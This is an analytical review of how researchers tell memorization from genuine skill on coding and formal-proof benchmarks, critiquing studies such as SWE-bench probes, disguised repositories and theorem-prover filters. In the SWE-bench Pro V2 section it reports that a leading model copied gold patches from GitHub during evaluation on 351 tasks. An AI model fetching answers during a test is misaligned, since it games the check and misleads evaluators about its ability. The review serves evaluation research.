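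OpenAI gives no such transcript for the other 30 tasks. GPT-5.2 is also a better programmer than o3, and may be better at choosing names that fit a project's conventions. Suppose all 31 came from the 82 flawed tasks. A model that had never seen the fixes would solve about 4 of the 82 if it could guess the unstated requirement 5% of the time, leaving 27 to explain, and about 33 if it could guess 40% of the time, enough to account for all 31. The true rate is probably much closer to 5% than to 40%, but nobody has measured it.

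### What a probing model can draw out

OpenAI then looked for recall directly. It gave GPT-5 the number, description, gold patch and tests of each task, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much each model revealed about the task beyond what GPT-5 had told it. For the cases with the highest rating, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.

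In the published example for GPT-5.2, the prompt contained the task number (django-11451) and part of the issue's title ("shouldn't make a database query when username is None"). The model named the method `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, wrote out the code around it, and added the same early return as the gold patch, with the condition `if username is None or password is None`.

| Detail in the answer | Does it follow from the hint? | What the match supports |
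|---|---|---|
| The check on `username` | Yes | Almost nothing |
| The method and the code around it | Only for someone who knows Django well | Recall of Django's source code |
| The check on `password` | No | Recall of the fix, or of a text that contains it |

Anyone who read the hint would check `username`, so only the check on `password` is evidence that the model remembered the fix. Even that check is not very surprising, since logging in requires both. If one programmer in ten would have added it unprompted, the model's adding it raises the odds of recall by a factor of at most ten.

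OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact gold patch, but the model put the check in the wrong place. Some websites identify people by something other than a username, such as an email address, and the function has a line that handles this. GPT-5.2 put the check before that line instead of after it, as the gold patch does, so its version would reject every login that depends on the line. This looks more like a remembered condition than one worked out from the code, although the model had no file to consult.

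The match also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 had trained on the benchmark or the patch. Later versions of Django's source code contain the same condition, so ordinary training on that code would have been enough to produce the match. Remembering the condition may also be no advantage on the real test, where the model sees the whole issue, because the person who reported the issue had suggested the same two-part check.

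In another published example, Gemini 3 Flash received only the number of a different Django task, django-11099, and recited the issue, the fix and the line numbers. The model couldn't have worked these out from the number, so this is very strong evidence of recall. But the issue text it recited includes the new pattern that usernames must match, so a model taking the test can copy the main part of the fix from the issue without having to remember it.

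Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. Nobody could guess the wording of the comment. However, the gold patch deletes those lines, so Claude had recalled the old code, which any model taking the test can read in the repository.

These examples show that all three models had seen material related to the benchmark. It is unclear how many tasks this affects, because OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks received the highest rating or how often the probe gives that rating to a task the model cannot have seen. The rate for unseen tasks may not be zero, because GPT-5 had the answer and 15 turns in which to hint at it. OpenAI could measure this rate by running the same probe on issues that developers fixed after the three models finished training. If 5% of those issues got the highest rating, about 25 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench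 Verified would get it without any recall.

The closest thing to such a control is an informal comparison with SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with larger tasks, on which OpenAI also ran the probe. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. But those tasks were public too, and OpenAI again gives no counts. The gold patches in SWE-bench Pro also often span several files, so we would expect fewer complete reproductions even if the models had seen them just as often.

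### Naming the file without seeing the repository

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, used a simpler probe and included comparison groups. They gave ten models an issue and the name of the project, but none of its files, and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on SWE-bench Verified:

| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues that mention no file path or import |
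|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

The abstract gives 53% as the highest score on projects outside the benchmark, slightly less than the paper's chart shows. By either figure, o3 could name the right file about half the time for issues that were not in any version of SWE-bench. It probably knew how these projects are organized, since they include NumPy and pandas, two of the most widely used Python libraries. For example, a bug in reading spreadsheets is likely to be in a file about reading spreadsheets. If a model that has never seen an issue can name the file 55% of the time, a correct answer multiplies the odds of recall by at most 1.8.

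The 21-point gap between the top and bottom rows is better evidence than the 76% on its own, but it has several possible causes. Reviewers had selected the Verified issues for clear descriptions, which makes the file easier to identify. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which come from the same projects and were not selected this way. Their gap is 10 points, or 13 without the issues that mention a path, with a standard error of about 5. Some of the newer issues may have been in o3's training data, in which case the gap would understate recall.

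In a second test, Liang and colleagues took a file, removed the functions that the developers' fix changes, and asked models to write them again. They measured the share of five-token runs in the output that also occur in the developers' fixed version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects, and 13.9% on other projects. So ordinary predictability accounts for about half of the overlap on Verified.

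Much of the rest probably comes from knowing the old code. On Verified, the Claude models' output was closer to the fixed functions than to the buggy ones, but only by a few percentage points. On the newer issues, most models' output was closer to the buggy version. This suggests they remembered the functions better than the fixes.

In a third test, Claude 4 Opus saw the code just before a change and completed at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks. This result is hard to interpret because some of these passages may be only a line or two long, and the researchers did not repeat the test on unseen code.

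In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to name the files that needed changing, first from the issue alone and then with a list of every file in the repository. The table shows how often it named at least one correct file.

| | Issue alone | Issue and list of files |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 84% |
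| Issues from January 2025 | 35% | 87% |

When given the list of file names, the model did as well on the newer issues as on the old ones. It had lacked only those names, which a model taking the real test can look up with one command. The memory this probe detects may therefore add little to the benchmark score.

Prathifkumar and colleagues put more weight on a stricter measure, which requires the model to name every file that the developers changed. With the list of files, the gap is still wide, at 76% for the Verified tasks and 43% for the newer ones. But the newer fixes seem to involve more files, since the model named at least one correct file for 87% of them and all the files for only 43%. For the Verified tasks, the two figures are close, as they would be if most of the fixes changed a single file.

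### The same bug in a disguised repository

The probes above show what models remember, but not how much that memory helps them. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on scores by disguising the repositories and having models solve the same tasks. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, makes four kinds of change to the repositories.

A language model first rewrites the issue, and a second one checks that nothing important is missing. The system then renames everything that belongs to the project, including files, functions and classes. It replaces each part of a name consistently, so if `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, "Query" would become "Ledger" in every other name too. The model being tested works only with the new names, while a translator converts its commands back and runs them on the real files. The third change shuffles the order of functions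 and classes within a file, except where one has to come before another. The fourth rewrites the code near the bug without changing what it does.

Reordering and rewriting could accidentally fix the bug or break something else, so the researchers ran the benchmark's tests on each altered repository. They kept it only if every test that had passed before still passed and the tests that expose the bug still failed. For each kind of change, reviewers also compared 100 random tasks with the originals.

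The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over three disguised versions of each task.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the issue | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Order within files | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Code near the bug | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 (44.6% to 36.2%) | −11.2 (46.8% to 35.6%) | −6.0 (72.8% to 66.8%) |

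A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, had the largest drop, 14.4 points. But the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks that showed the most evidence of leakage in an earlier experiment, so its result isn't directly comparable with the others.

Most of the loss came from the new names, which could make the tasks harder for anyone. A programmer who has never heard of Django can guess that a `QuerySet` has something to do with database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting. As a control, the researchers used 110 issues filed after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise.

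The comparison of old and fresh tasks is a difference in differences, as with the altered mathematics problems. It implies that familiarity explains the whole 11.2-point drop, but the control is too small to support so exact a conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction in the control's 19 successes would be only 4 or 5 issues, a difference that could easily disappear by chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise does not make the tasks intrinsically harder, but their result is also consistent with a moderate increase in difficulty. A few hundred fresh issues and more than one model would make the control much more informative.

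Effort is a more sensitive measure than the solve rate, because it can change even when the model still succeeds. With the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more actions per task on SWE-bench Verified and 8% more on the fresh issues. Over 80% of the extra actions on Verified were for finding things, such as searching and reading files, and few were for editing or testing. In one Django task, the model took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same final patch.

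The large difference in effort between old and fresh tasks is good evidence that the models were benefiting from familiarity. The disguise also increased effort by 8% on fresh tasks, whose fixes cannot be in the training data. Unhelpful names may explain this increase, but so may familiarity with the project, because a fresh issue can come from an old and famous repository. Chen and colleagues report that the extra effort on fresh issues was greater in widely used, long-standing projects, which supports the second explanation.

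Both the drop in score and the pattern of effort fit familiarity with Django's code better than recall of specific patches. The fourth change rewrote the code around the bug, which would also have made a remembered patch less useful, yet that change alone lowered the score by at most 2.8 points. An engineer who had worked on Django for ten years would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. This familiarity is useful to people who want help with Django, but it will not help with a company's private code, so SWE-bench Verified probably overstates how well models do on such code.

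The experiment also can't measure how many fixes the models remember. A model may remember the idea of a fix and apply it under the new names, and then the disguise would not lower its score. Models that explore more may also make up for the loss of familiar names. DeepSeek-v4-Flash took about four times as many actions as GPT-5.4-mini on the original tasks, and it lost the fewest points.

Without the disguise, it would be hard to judge the effect of familiarity by comparing scores on old and fresh tasks. GPT-5.4-mini scored almost 30 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the fresh issues, but reviewers had screened the Verified tasks for clarity and most are quick to fix, so the gap may partly reflect easier tasks.

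### Does giving the same answer every time show recall?

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, proposes a test that needs neither altered repositories nor fresh tasks. A model solves the same task several times in separate sessions. Song assumes that a model will reproduce a remembered patch every time, while a model that reasons will produce different patches, because small random differences in the computation remain even when it always picks its most likely token. The contamination score of a task is

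$$0.5\,\bar g + 0.3\,(1 - d) + 0.2\,(1 - \sigma_g)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average similarity of the patches to the gold patch, $d$ is their diversity and $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the similarity. A score of 0.6 or more counts as contamination.

This formula also gives predictable fixes a high score. If an issue has one obvious solution, a competent model will write it every time and match the gold patch, so the task will score 1, the maximum. The score needs a correction for target entropy, which Song does not make.

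Song tried the method on nine tasks, with five attempts each by Claude Opus 4.6. The two highest scores, 1.000 and 0.956, were for django-11451 and django-11099. On both tasks, the model wrote identical patches in all five attempts, in about five seconds and without any analysis. Song takes this as recall, but the model could also have copied the fix from the issue text it was given, since the reporter had described the fix in both cases. Copying would also be fast, need no analysis and give the same result each time. Song cites an earlier finding that for about a third of successful patches on SWE-bench, the solution was in the issue or its comments.

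The statistical result is also weaker than it looks. Song reports that the scores perfectly separate contaminated tasks from the rest, but the final labels depend on how the model behaved in the experiment, not on whether it had seen the fixes. In the groups Song chose beforehand, one of the three suspected tasks, the Astropy task where Claude had recalled only deleted code, scored 0.509, below one control's 0.529.

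Repeated attempts could still be useful with a comparison group. If a model wrote identical patches across attempts for 60% of old issues but only 20% of fresh ones, and the fixes were similar in length and predictability, something else would have to explain the difference. Without such a comparison, low diversity shows only that the model strongly favors one answer, not why.

Another approach is to check successful solutions for copying by comparing them with the gold patch. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE Atlas* for tasks that involved either reorganizing code without changing its behavior or writing tests. They measured overlap as the number of added lines the two patches share, divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. The average overlap for reorganizing code was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. For writing tests, it was between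 0.08 and 0.11.

If two patches of equal length score 0.51, about two thirds of the lines in each also occur in the other, and at 0.35 about half do. This is more than the third to a half that Raghavendra and colleagues infer from the first two figures. Even so, the overlap may not indicate recall, because reorganizing code mostly means moving existing lines, and any correct solution will contain many of them. Tests can be written in many more ways, so the low overlap there is better evidence against copying.

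The researchers say they would expect a cluster of near-perfect matches if models were reciting the gold patches. They report that the distribution doesn't fit this, but publish only averages, and an average of 0.51 could be consistent with such a cluster. They also acknowledge that the check does not rule out memorization. Meeus and colleagues found that code models can reproduce what a function does in quite different words, which a comparison of lines would miss.

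When the task leaves enough freedom in how to write the code, the same kind of comparison can give clear evidence of recall. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build an entire codebase from a specification and measures the share of 12-token runs in the output that also occur in the original project. This share reached 98% for Claude Fable 5 and was above 75% in 13 cases, while for GPT-5.6 Sol it never exceeded 15%. With GPT-5.6 Sol as a rough reference, the specifications evidently don't dictate the text of the code, so an overlap of 98% is very hard to explain without recall. The overlap doesn't show that Claude would have failed to build the project without that memory.

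### Coding tests after SWE-bench Pro V2

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, for much the same reasons as in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

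In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Where the tests required something the instructions didn't mention, engineers added it to the instructions. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the gold patch, then had to solve the new version from the text alone.

They also stopped models from looking up the answers during the test by blocking internet access and removing the fix from the repository's history. Before this change, one leading model had copied the gold patch from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. So the model could solve many of these tasks without copying from GitHub, whether by skill or from memory. Models may likewise recall many answers from training that they could have worked out themselves.

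On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. Dan and colleagues state that their protocol stops models from retrieving answers during the test but not from memorizing them in training, since the fixes were public before developers trained these models. The 99.4% score therefore shows that the model can produce working fixes for these tasks without looking them up, but not how many tasks it could have solved without having seen the fixes in training.

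The repairs also removed a way of detecting recall. One task asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test expects "Sample" where the original instructions led models to answer "Sample.app". No model solved the task until engineers added the missing rule, after which all five models they tried solved it. A model that remembered the gold patch could have passed without the rule, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with `edit_only`. The early failures are therefore some evidence that the models did not remember this fix, or at least could not use what they remembered. Benchmark designers could keep a few unrepaired tasks in a separate, unscored set and treat any success on them as a possible sign of recall.

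Another option is to write tasks that have no published solution. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) contains 199 new tasks set in an existing open-source library for numerical computing. Any patch counts as a success if it passes the library's tests and the tests the model adds for the new feature, so there is no single reference solution to remember. The best system passed 64.8% of the tasks. But the model writes most of the tests for the new feature, so a pass does not guarantee that the feature is complete. Yan and Kjolstad also warn that the tasks and successful patches may end up in later training data.

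## Does a machine-checked proof show that the model can prove theorems?

Tests check only a sample of what a program does, so a patch can pass and still be wrong. A *proof assistant* removes that doubt in mathematics by checking every step of a proof written in a formal language. The one that most AI researchers use is Lean. Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem sum_swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := by
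  omega
```

The first line states that $a + b = b + a$ for all natural numbers. The second line proves it by calling `omega`, a *tactic*, which is a command that builds part of a proof automatically. `omega` can prove simple statements about adding and comparing whole numbers. We could instead write `exact Nat.add_comm a b`, which cites a theorem that Lean already has. Lean turns either version into a fully detailed proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks it.

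If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem holds. But the kernel accepts a valid proof by `omega` whether the model copied the tactic from a training file or chose it after reading the statement. Checking therefore rules out wrong proofs that look right, but it doesn't help us tell recall from competence.

Even the verdict on a proof depends on the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let the `apply?` tactic report success without producing a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a family of models trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug.

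### How predictable a formal proof can be

*s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HOL Light, another proof assistant. The theorem states that for machine words $p$ and $q$, "$p$ or not $q$" equals "not (not $p$ and $q$)". The published proof is `REPEAT GEN_TAC THEN WORD_BITWISE_TAC`. The first half introduces the variables, and the second half calls a tactic for bitwise identities between words, like this one. Many competent users would write the same line, so a word-for-word match would be almost no evidence of recall.

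A second accepted proof of this theorem uses two library lemmas, `WORD_NOT_AND` and `WORD_NOT_NOT`. A model might have to remember those names, but they also describe what the lemmas state. Lean's library has similar naming conventions. For example, `sq_nonneg` states that squares are never negative. Someone who knows the conventions can often guess the name of a lemma they have never seen.

Models evidently do guess, because they also produce names that don't exist. When Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prepared training data for *Pythagoras-Prover*, their family of Lean provers, unknown names made up 10.8% of the errors in failed proofs. A model could have recalled some of these, since they may be old names that the library has since changed, but it can't have recalled names that never existed.

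Details that look arbitrary can be derivable too. In one of their training examples, $a$ and $b$ are positive, $b = a + 9$ and $ab = 360$, and the task is to prove that $2(a+b) = 78$. The main step is

```
nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - 15), sq_nonneg (a + 24), ha]
```

Here `nlinarith` is a tactic that searches for a proof of an inequality, and the brackets contain hints for the search. Anyone who solves $a^2 + 9a = 360$ gets 15 and −24 and could supply the same hints, so the numbers 15 and 24 don't identify this particular proof.

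A proof of several hundred lines leaves many more choices, such as which intermediate results to prove and in what order, so a long match can still be strong evidence of recall.

The checker also lets a solver succeed by guessing repeatedly. Researchers often report *pass@N*, the share of theorems for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. Suppose exactly one of twenty standard tactics proves a theorem, and a solver picks one at random on each attempt. It will succeed 5% of the time with one attempt and 81% of the time with 32, without remembering the proof or understanding the theorem.

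### Automation as a baseline

We can measure how much of a benchmark needs neither memory nor skill by running the automation alone. A short program tries each standard tactic, and perhaps some combinations of two or three, on every theorem. If the tactics prove 40% of the theorems and a model proves 88%, including all of that 40%, then the model has proved 80% of the theorems the tactics couldn't prove (48 of the remaining 60 percentage points). Researchers could then look for recall among those theorems only.

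Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran such a baseline in *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*. Their benchmark, NTP4VC, has 600 *verification conditions*, statements that must hold for a program to be correct. The conditions come from verified software, including parts of the Linux kernel, and the researchers translated each one into Lean and two other proof languages, Isabelle and Rocq. These two languages have tools called *hammers*, which pass a theorem to several general-purpose automatic provers.

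Isabelle's hammer proved 18.0% of the conditions and Rocq's proved 5.67%. The best language model proved 2.08% with one attempt and 11.46% with eight, both in Isabelle. That model could call Isabelle's hammer and still did worse than the hammer alone.

The exact percentages depend on how Xu and colleagues built the benchmark. They deliberately included enough easy conditions for a third set of automatic provers to solve 20 to 25%, and they deleted hints that programmers had written to help such provers. But the comparison shows that a model can score above zero on a formal benchmark without proving anything that older automation couldn't.

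Another option is to ban the automation. In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a program generate new theorems, so there were no published proofs to recall. Some were equations that mix arithmetic with bitwise operations, and for these the researchers banned a tactic that passes the problem to an external solver. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model proved 12% of these equations, with 16 attempts at each. It proved 57.5% of the theorems about whether a small Turing machine (a simple abstract computer) ever halts.

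Banning automated tactics tests whether a model can do the algebra itself, but a working mathematician would just use them. For most claims about competence, it seems better to allow these tactics and report what they can prove without the model.

### Screening training data for known theorems

Developers of provers also try to remove benchmark theorems from their training data, and the predictability of formal text makes this difficult. Leang and colleagues discard a training example if it fails any of five checks. The checks look for:

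- an identical statement, after renaming variables and removing formatting
- a shared run of 10 tokens in prose or 5 in Lean
- similar meaning, as judged by a language model's numerical representation of the text
- a statement that Lean treats as the same theorem
- a proof whose sequence of tactics is nearly the same once names and constants are gone

The window is shorter for Lean because formal code has lower entropy. This reasoning seems backwards if the aim is to identify copies, since a match in predictable text is weaker evidence of copying. Declaring a single real number in Lean, `(x : ℝ)`, takes five tokens if each symbol counts as one. Unless the filter ignores such declarations, it would remove many unrelated theorems. Comparing tactic sequences has the same problem with short proofs, since thousands of theorems are proved with just `nlinarith` and some hints.

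Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Prover*, use the opposite rule: they compare whole theorem statements and automatically accept a match only if the statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, so that short, generic statements don't count. This minimum length is a rough version of the entropy cutoff for predictable text. They found 29 of their 2,137 benchmark problems in a training collection of 33.7 billion tokens and removed them.

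The count of 29 is probably too low. The rule ignores the theorem's name and standardizes some symbols but otherwise requires an exact match, so it can miss a copy with renamed variables or the same problem formalized differently. The researchers set approximate matches aside for manual review and did not count them.

The removed examples made up at most 0.034% of the training tokens, but 16 of the 29 problems came from miniF2F, a popular benchmark with only 244 theorems in its test set. If a prover could solve those 16 only by recall, they would add 6.6 percentage points to its score. The share of a benchmark that appears in the training data is therefore more informative than the share of training tokens it accounts for.

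These checks also cover only the data that the developers added. Both teams started from Qwen models, which had already been trained on other text. MiniF2F takes some of its problems from MATH, and an earlier Qwen model had clearly been trained on many MATH questions. A prover may therefore recall an ordinary written solution even if its training data never included a formal one. It would still have to translate that solution into Lean, which takes considerable skill.

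### Altered theorems

MiniF2F consists of competition problems for high-school students, some from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Leang and colleagues made MiniF2F-ALF from its test theorems. A language model wrote five variants of each, for example by changing numbers, renaming variables or generalizing the claim, and the researchers kept the two that differed most from the original, for a total of 488. Each prover had 32 attempts per theorem.

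| Prover | MiniF2F | MiniF2F-ALF | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 points |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.8 points |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 points |

All the provers tested did worse on the altered theorems. The drop could come from recall, added difficulty or chance, as with altered mathematics problems in general.

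The pattern of failures suggests that the altered theorems are harder. In a detailed comparison of four provers (the three above and a smaller Goedel-Prover-V2), all four failed on 9.0% of the original theorems and 13.9% of the altered ones. That 4.9-point increase is at least as large as the drop for any prover in the table. If each prover had memorized a different set of proofs, we would expect them to fail on different altered theorems. They could have memorized the same proofs, especially since Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote many of the proofs that Pythagoras-Prover trained on. But some of the altered theorems could also be much harder than the originals, or false.

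The researchers ran every altered statement through Lean's compiler and had a language model confirm that it was well formed. Neither check shows that a statement is true. If we change 78 to 80 in the example above, the statement still compiles, but nobody can prove it. Trying to prove the negation of each of the 68 variants that every prover failed on would be an easy way to find out how many are false.

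Leang and colleagues had also trained Pythagoras-Prover on about two million examples, many made by the same kind of alteration. They expected this to make the prover more robust, and they cite the small drop for the 4-billion-parameter version as evidence. But the larger version lost slightly more than the Goedel prover of the same size, so the evidence is weak. The training also makes MiniF2F-ALF a less independent test of their models.

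*Ineq-Comp* (2025) tests models on simple transformations of inequalities. To take an invented example, anyone who can prove $a^2 + b^2 \ge 2ab$ can prove $a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 \ge 2ab + 2cd$ by using the first inequality twice. The second is hardly any harder for a person, but it can be harder for the tactic `nlinarith`, which multiplies pairs of known facts together. Doubling the number of facts roughly quadruples the number of products to consider. A model that passes the whole inequality to this tactic may therefore fail on the longer version because the search takes too long, even if it never memorized a proof of the shorter one.

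Rao and colleagues use a milder alteration in their benchmark of 2,284 theorems, which come from an Amazon Web Services cryptographic library whose formal proofs are public. They print each theorem with the type of every part written out, to make memorized statements harder to recognize. This works for only about 70% of the theorems, because HOL Light can't always parse its own printed output correctly. The rest keep their original form.

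Like new wording in a mathematics problem, this change leaves the published answer valid, so a lower score could mean that the longer text is harder to read. Comparing scores with and without the change would help, but the published baseline gives only an overall score. GPT-5.3-Codex proved 5.3% of the theorems with one attempt each at its higher effort setting, so public proofs evidently didn't make this benchmark easy.

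An automation baseline would be especially useful here. The model's score amounts to about 120 theorems, and the benchmark has 311 lemmas about bit vectors. If the two-tactic proof shown earlier works for 40% of those lemmas, that proof alone would match the model's score.

### New lemmas and new theorems

Researchers can also control which lemmas a prover has seen. If they split a library of theorems at random into training and test sets, many test theorems will closely resemble training theorems whose proofs use the same lemmas. LeanDojo, a set of tools and data from 2023, introduced a stricter split in which each test proof uses at least one lemma that no training proof uses, so imitating a similar proof helps less. But this works only if developers control everything the model trains on, and current models have probably seen Lean's whole public library on the web.

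Remembering lemmas is part of being a good prover, and two recent experiments measured how much access to lemmas or earlier proofs helps a model that still has to write the proof itself. Zhu and colleagues gave the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model a search tool for Lean's library. Its score rose only from 90.2% to 91.3% on miniF2F, but from 19% to 29% on a set of difficult problems in abstract algebra. In *ProofEvolve*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave a model access to 5,546 proofs that their system had found earlier, which raised its score by about four points on 744 theorems that were not among the sources of those proofs. Randomly chosen proofs from the same collection didn't help, so the benefit came from finding relevant ones.

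By late 2026, the older benchmarks left little room to compare provers. An early version of Goedel-Prover from 2025 proved 57.6% of miniF2F's test theorems, given 32 attempts at each. Zhu and colleagues report 97.1% with a single attempt, although their prover can check and revise its work many times within that attempt. At this level, as with grade-school arithmetic, even a prover that had memorized every proof might score almost as well on altered theorems.

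Proving a new theorem is better evidence of competence than proving an old one. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe EasyProver, which runs many copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 together with Lean's automation. It proved 669 of the 672 theorems in PutnamBench, a set of older university competition problems. It also proved all six problems from the 2026 IMO, which took place after Fable 5 was released, so the model can't have seen their solutions in training.

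EasyProver also proved or disproved 597 of the 600 conditions in NTP4VC. Xu and colleagues had argued that proofs of most of these conditions had never existed, because the original verification tools don't store detailed proofs and couldn't prove the harder versions. The result is therefore much better evidence of competence than a similar score on miniF2F. But it is evidence about the whole system, not just the model, because EasyProver tries many automatic tactics at each step.

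Ganguly and colleagues then generated thousands of new statements about translated computer programs. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, with 30 minutes for each. The researchers designed these tasks to be hard, and the tasks involve details that competition problems don't, such as integers that overflow. Some of the unproved statements may also be false. For these reasons, the difference from PutnamBench should not be attributed to recall.

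### Defective statements

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. For example, Lean defines $2 - 3$ as 0 for natural numbers, and it defines division by zero as 0. A translator who forgets these conventions can produce a statement that is false or much easier than intended.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found an extreme case in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. To express that $N$ was the smallest period of an object, an early version of one problem assumed that no smaller number was a period. But 0 is always a period under the formal definition, so the assumption was false. Anything follows from a false assumption, so a prover could prove the theorem in a few words without doing any combinatorics. The proof would be valid, and the model need not have seen it before. Someone who read only the informal problem would mistake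 the proof for evidence of skill.

They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks and confirmed 398 defects by machine. Half were in ProverBench, where problem files contained *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof and that a prover could cite. The revised version of miniF2F that Leang and colleagues used had only one confirmed defect. Such defects are thus too rare to explain the high scores on miniF2F, but the checks can't detect a true statement that is easier than the original problem.

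Defects can also lower scores. The researchers corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Scores fell, however, when the researchers tested provers on a corrected version of ProofNet, an undergraduate mathematics benchmark in which some statements had been too weak. Someone who compared the old and new versions without knowing about the corrections could easily mistake that drop for a sign of recall.

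Provers are good at finding weak statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than he had intended, and nobody noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. When a model proves a supposedly hard theorem in a few lines, it is worth rereading the statement before asking whether the model remembered the proof.

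## How can a developer show that a benchmark gain is not recall?

A developer is best placed to find out whether recall explains a new model's gain over its predecessor on an old benchmark, because it has the training data and can run further experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a detailed attempt to do this. Mythos Preview scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, on three sets of bug-fixing tasks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages.

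The tasks in all three sets come from public repositories. Anthropic filters benchmark material out of its training data, but it still found signs of memorization in each set. In one case, the model apparently didn't need recall, because it had already developed and tested its own fix, but at the end it seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions.

### Removing suspicious fixes

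Anthropic built an auditor from Claude that compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability of memorization. The auditor looks for signs such as code copied word for word where other approaches exist, or distinctive comments that match the original. Anthropic instructs it to discount overlap that any competent solver would produce, which is an informal correction for target entropy. A separate rule flags patches whose comments substantially match those in the gold patch.

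Both detectors checked every attempt by Mythos Preview and two older Claude models. If they flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic dropped the problem and rescored all the models on the rest. It repeated this for every cutoff on the auditor's probability. At a cutoff of 0.7, the filter removed 8 to 15% of the problems in each benchmark, and the lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cutoff, and Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement.

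Scoring every model on the same problems keeps the comparison fair. Anthropic also calls the rule conservative against Mythos Preview, because it removes problems that the older models may have memorized. But removing those problems will often widen Mythos Preview's lead. If Mythos Preview and an older model both solved a problem, dropping it leaves the difference in their number of successes unchanged but divides that difference by fewer problems.

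### What a stable lead establishes

A lead that holds at every cutoff is little evidence that the detector works well, because a detector that assigned probabilities at random would also leave the lead about the same at every cutoff.

kmdupr33, in *anthropic-error*, the code for an objection on the blog Philosophical Hacker, simulated a case in which the whole gain comes from recall. Opus 4.6 solves 80% of 500 problems, and Mythos Preview solves the same ones plus half of the rest from memory. The simulated detector gives every problem a random score from 0.05 to 0.9, then raises the score of each recalled one by 0.1 to 0.65, up to a limit of 0.9. It therefore responds to recall, but poorly. At a cutoff of 0.7, the expected lead is still 9.4 points, compared with 10 before filtering.

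However, the simulation filters each model by its own scores, so the two models are left with different sets of problems. Under Anthropic's rule, the simulated lead would fall to about 4.5 points, and the filter would remove 28% of the problems. The real filter removed at most about half as many. The simulation as written therefore does not reproduce Anthropic's result.

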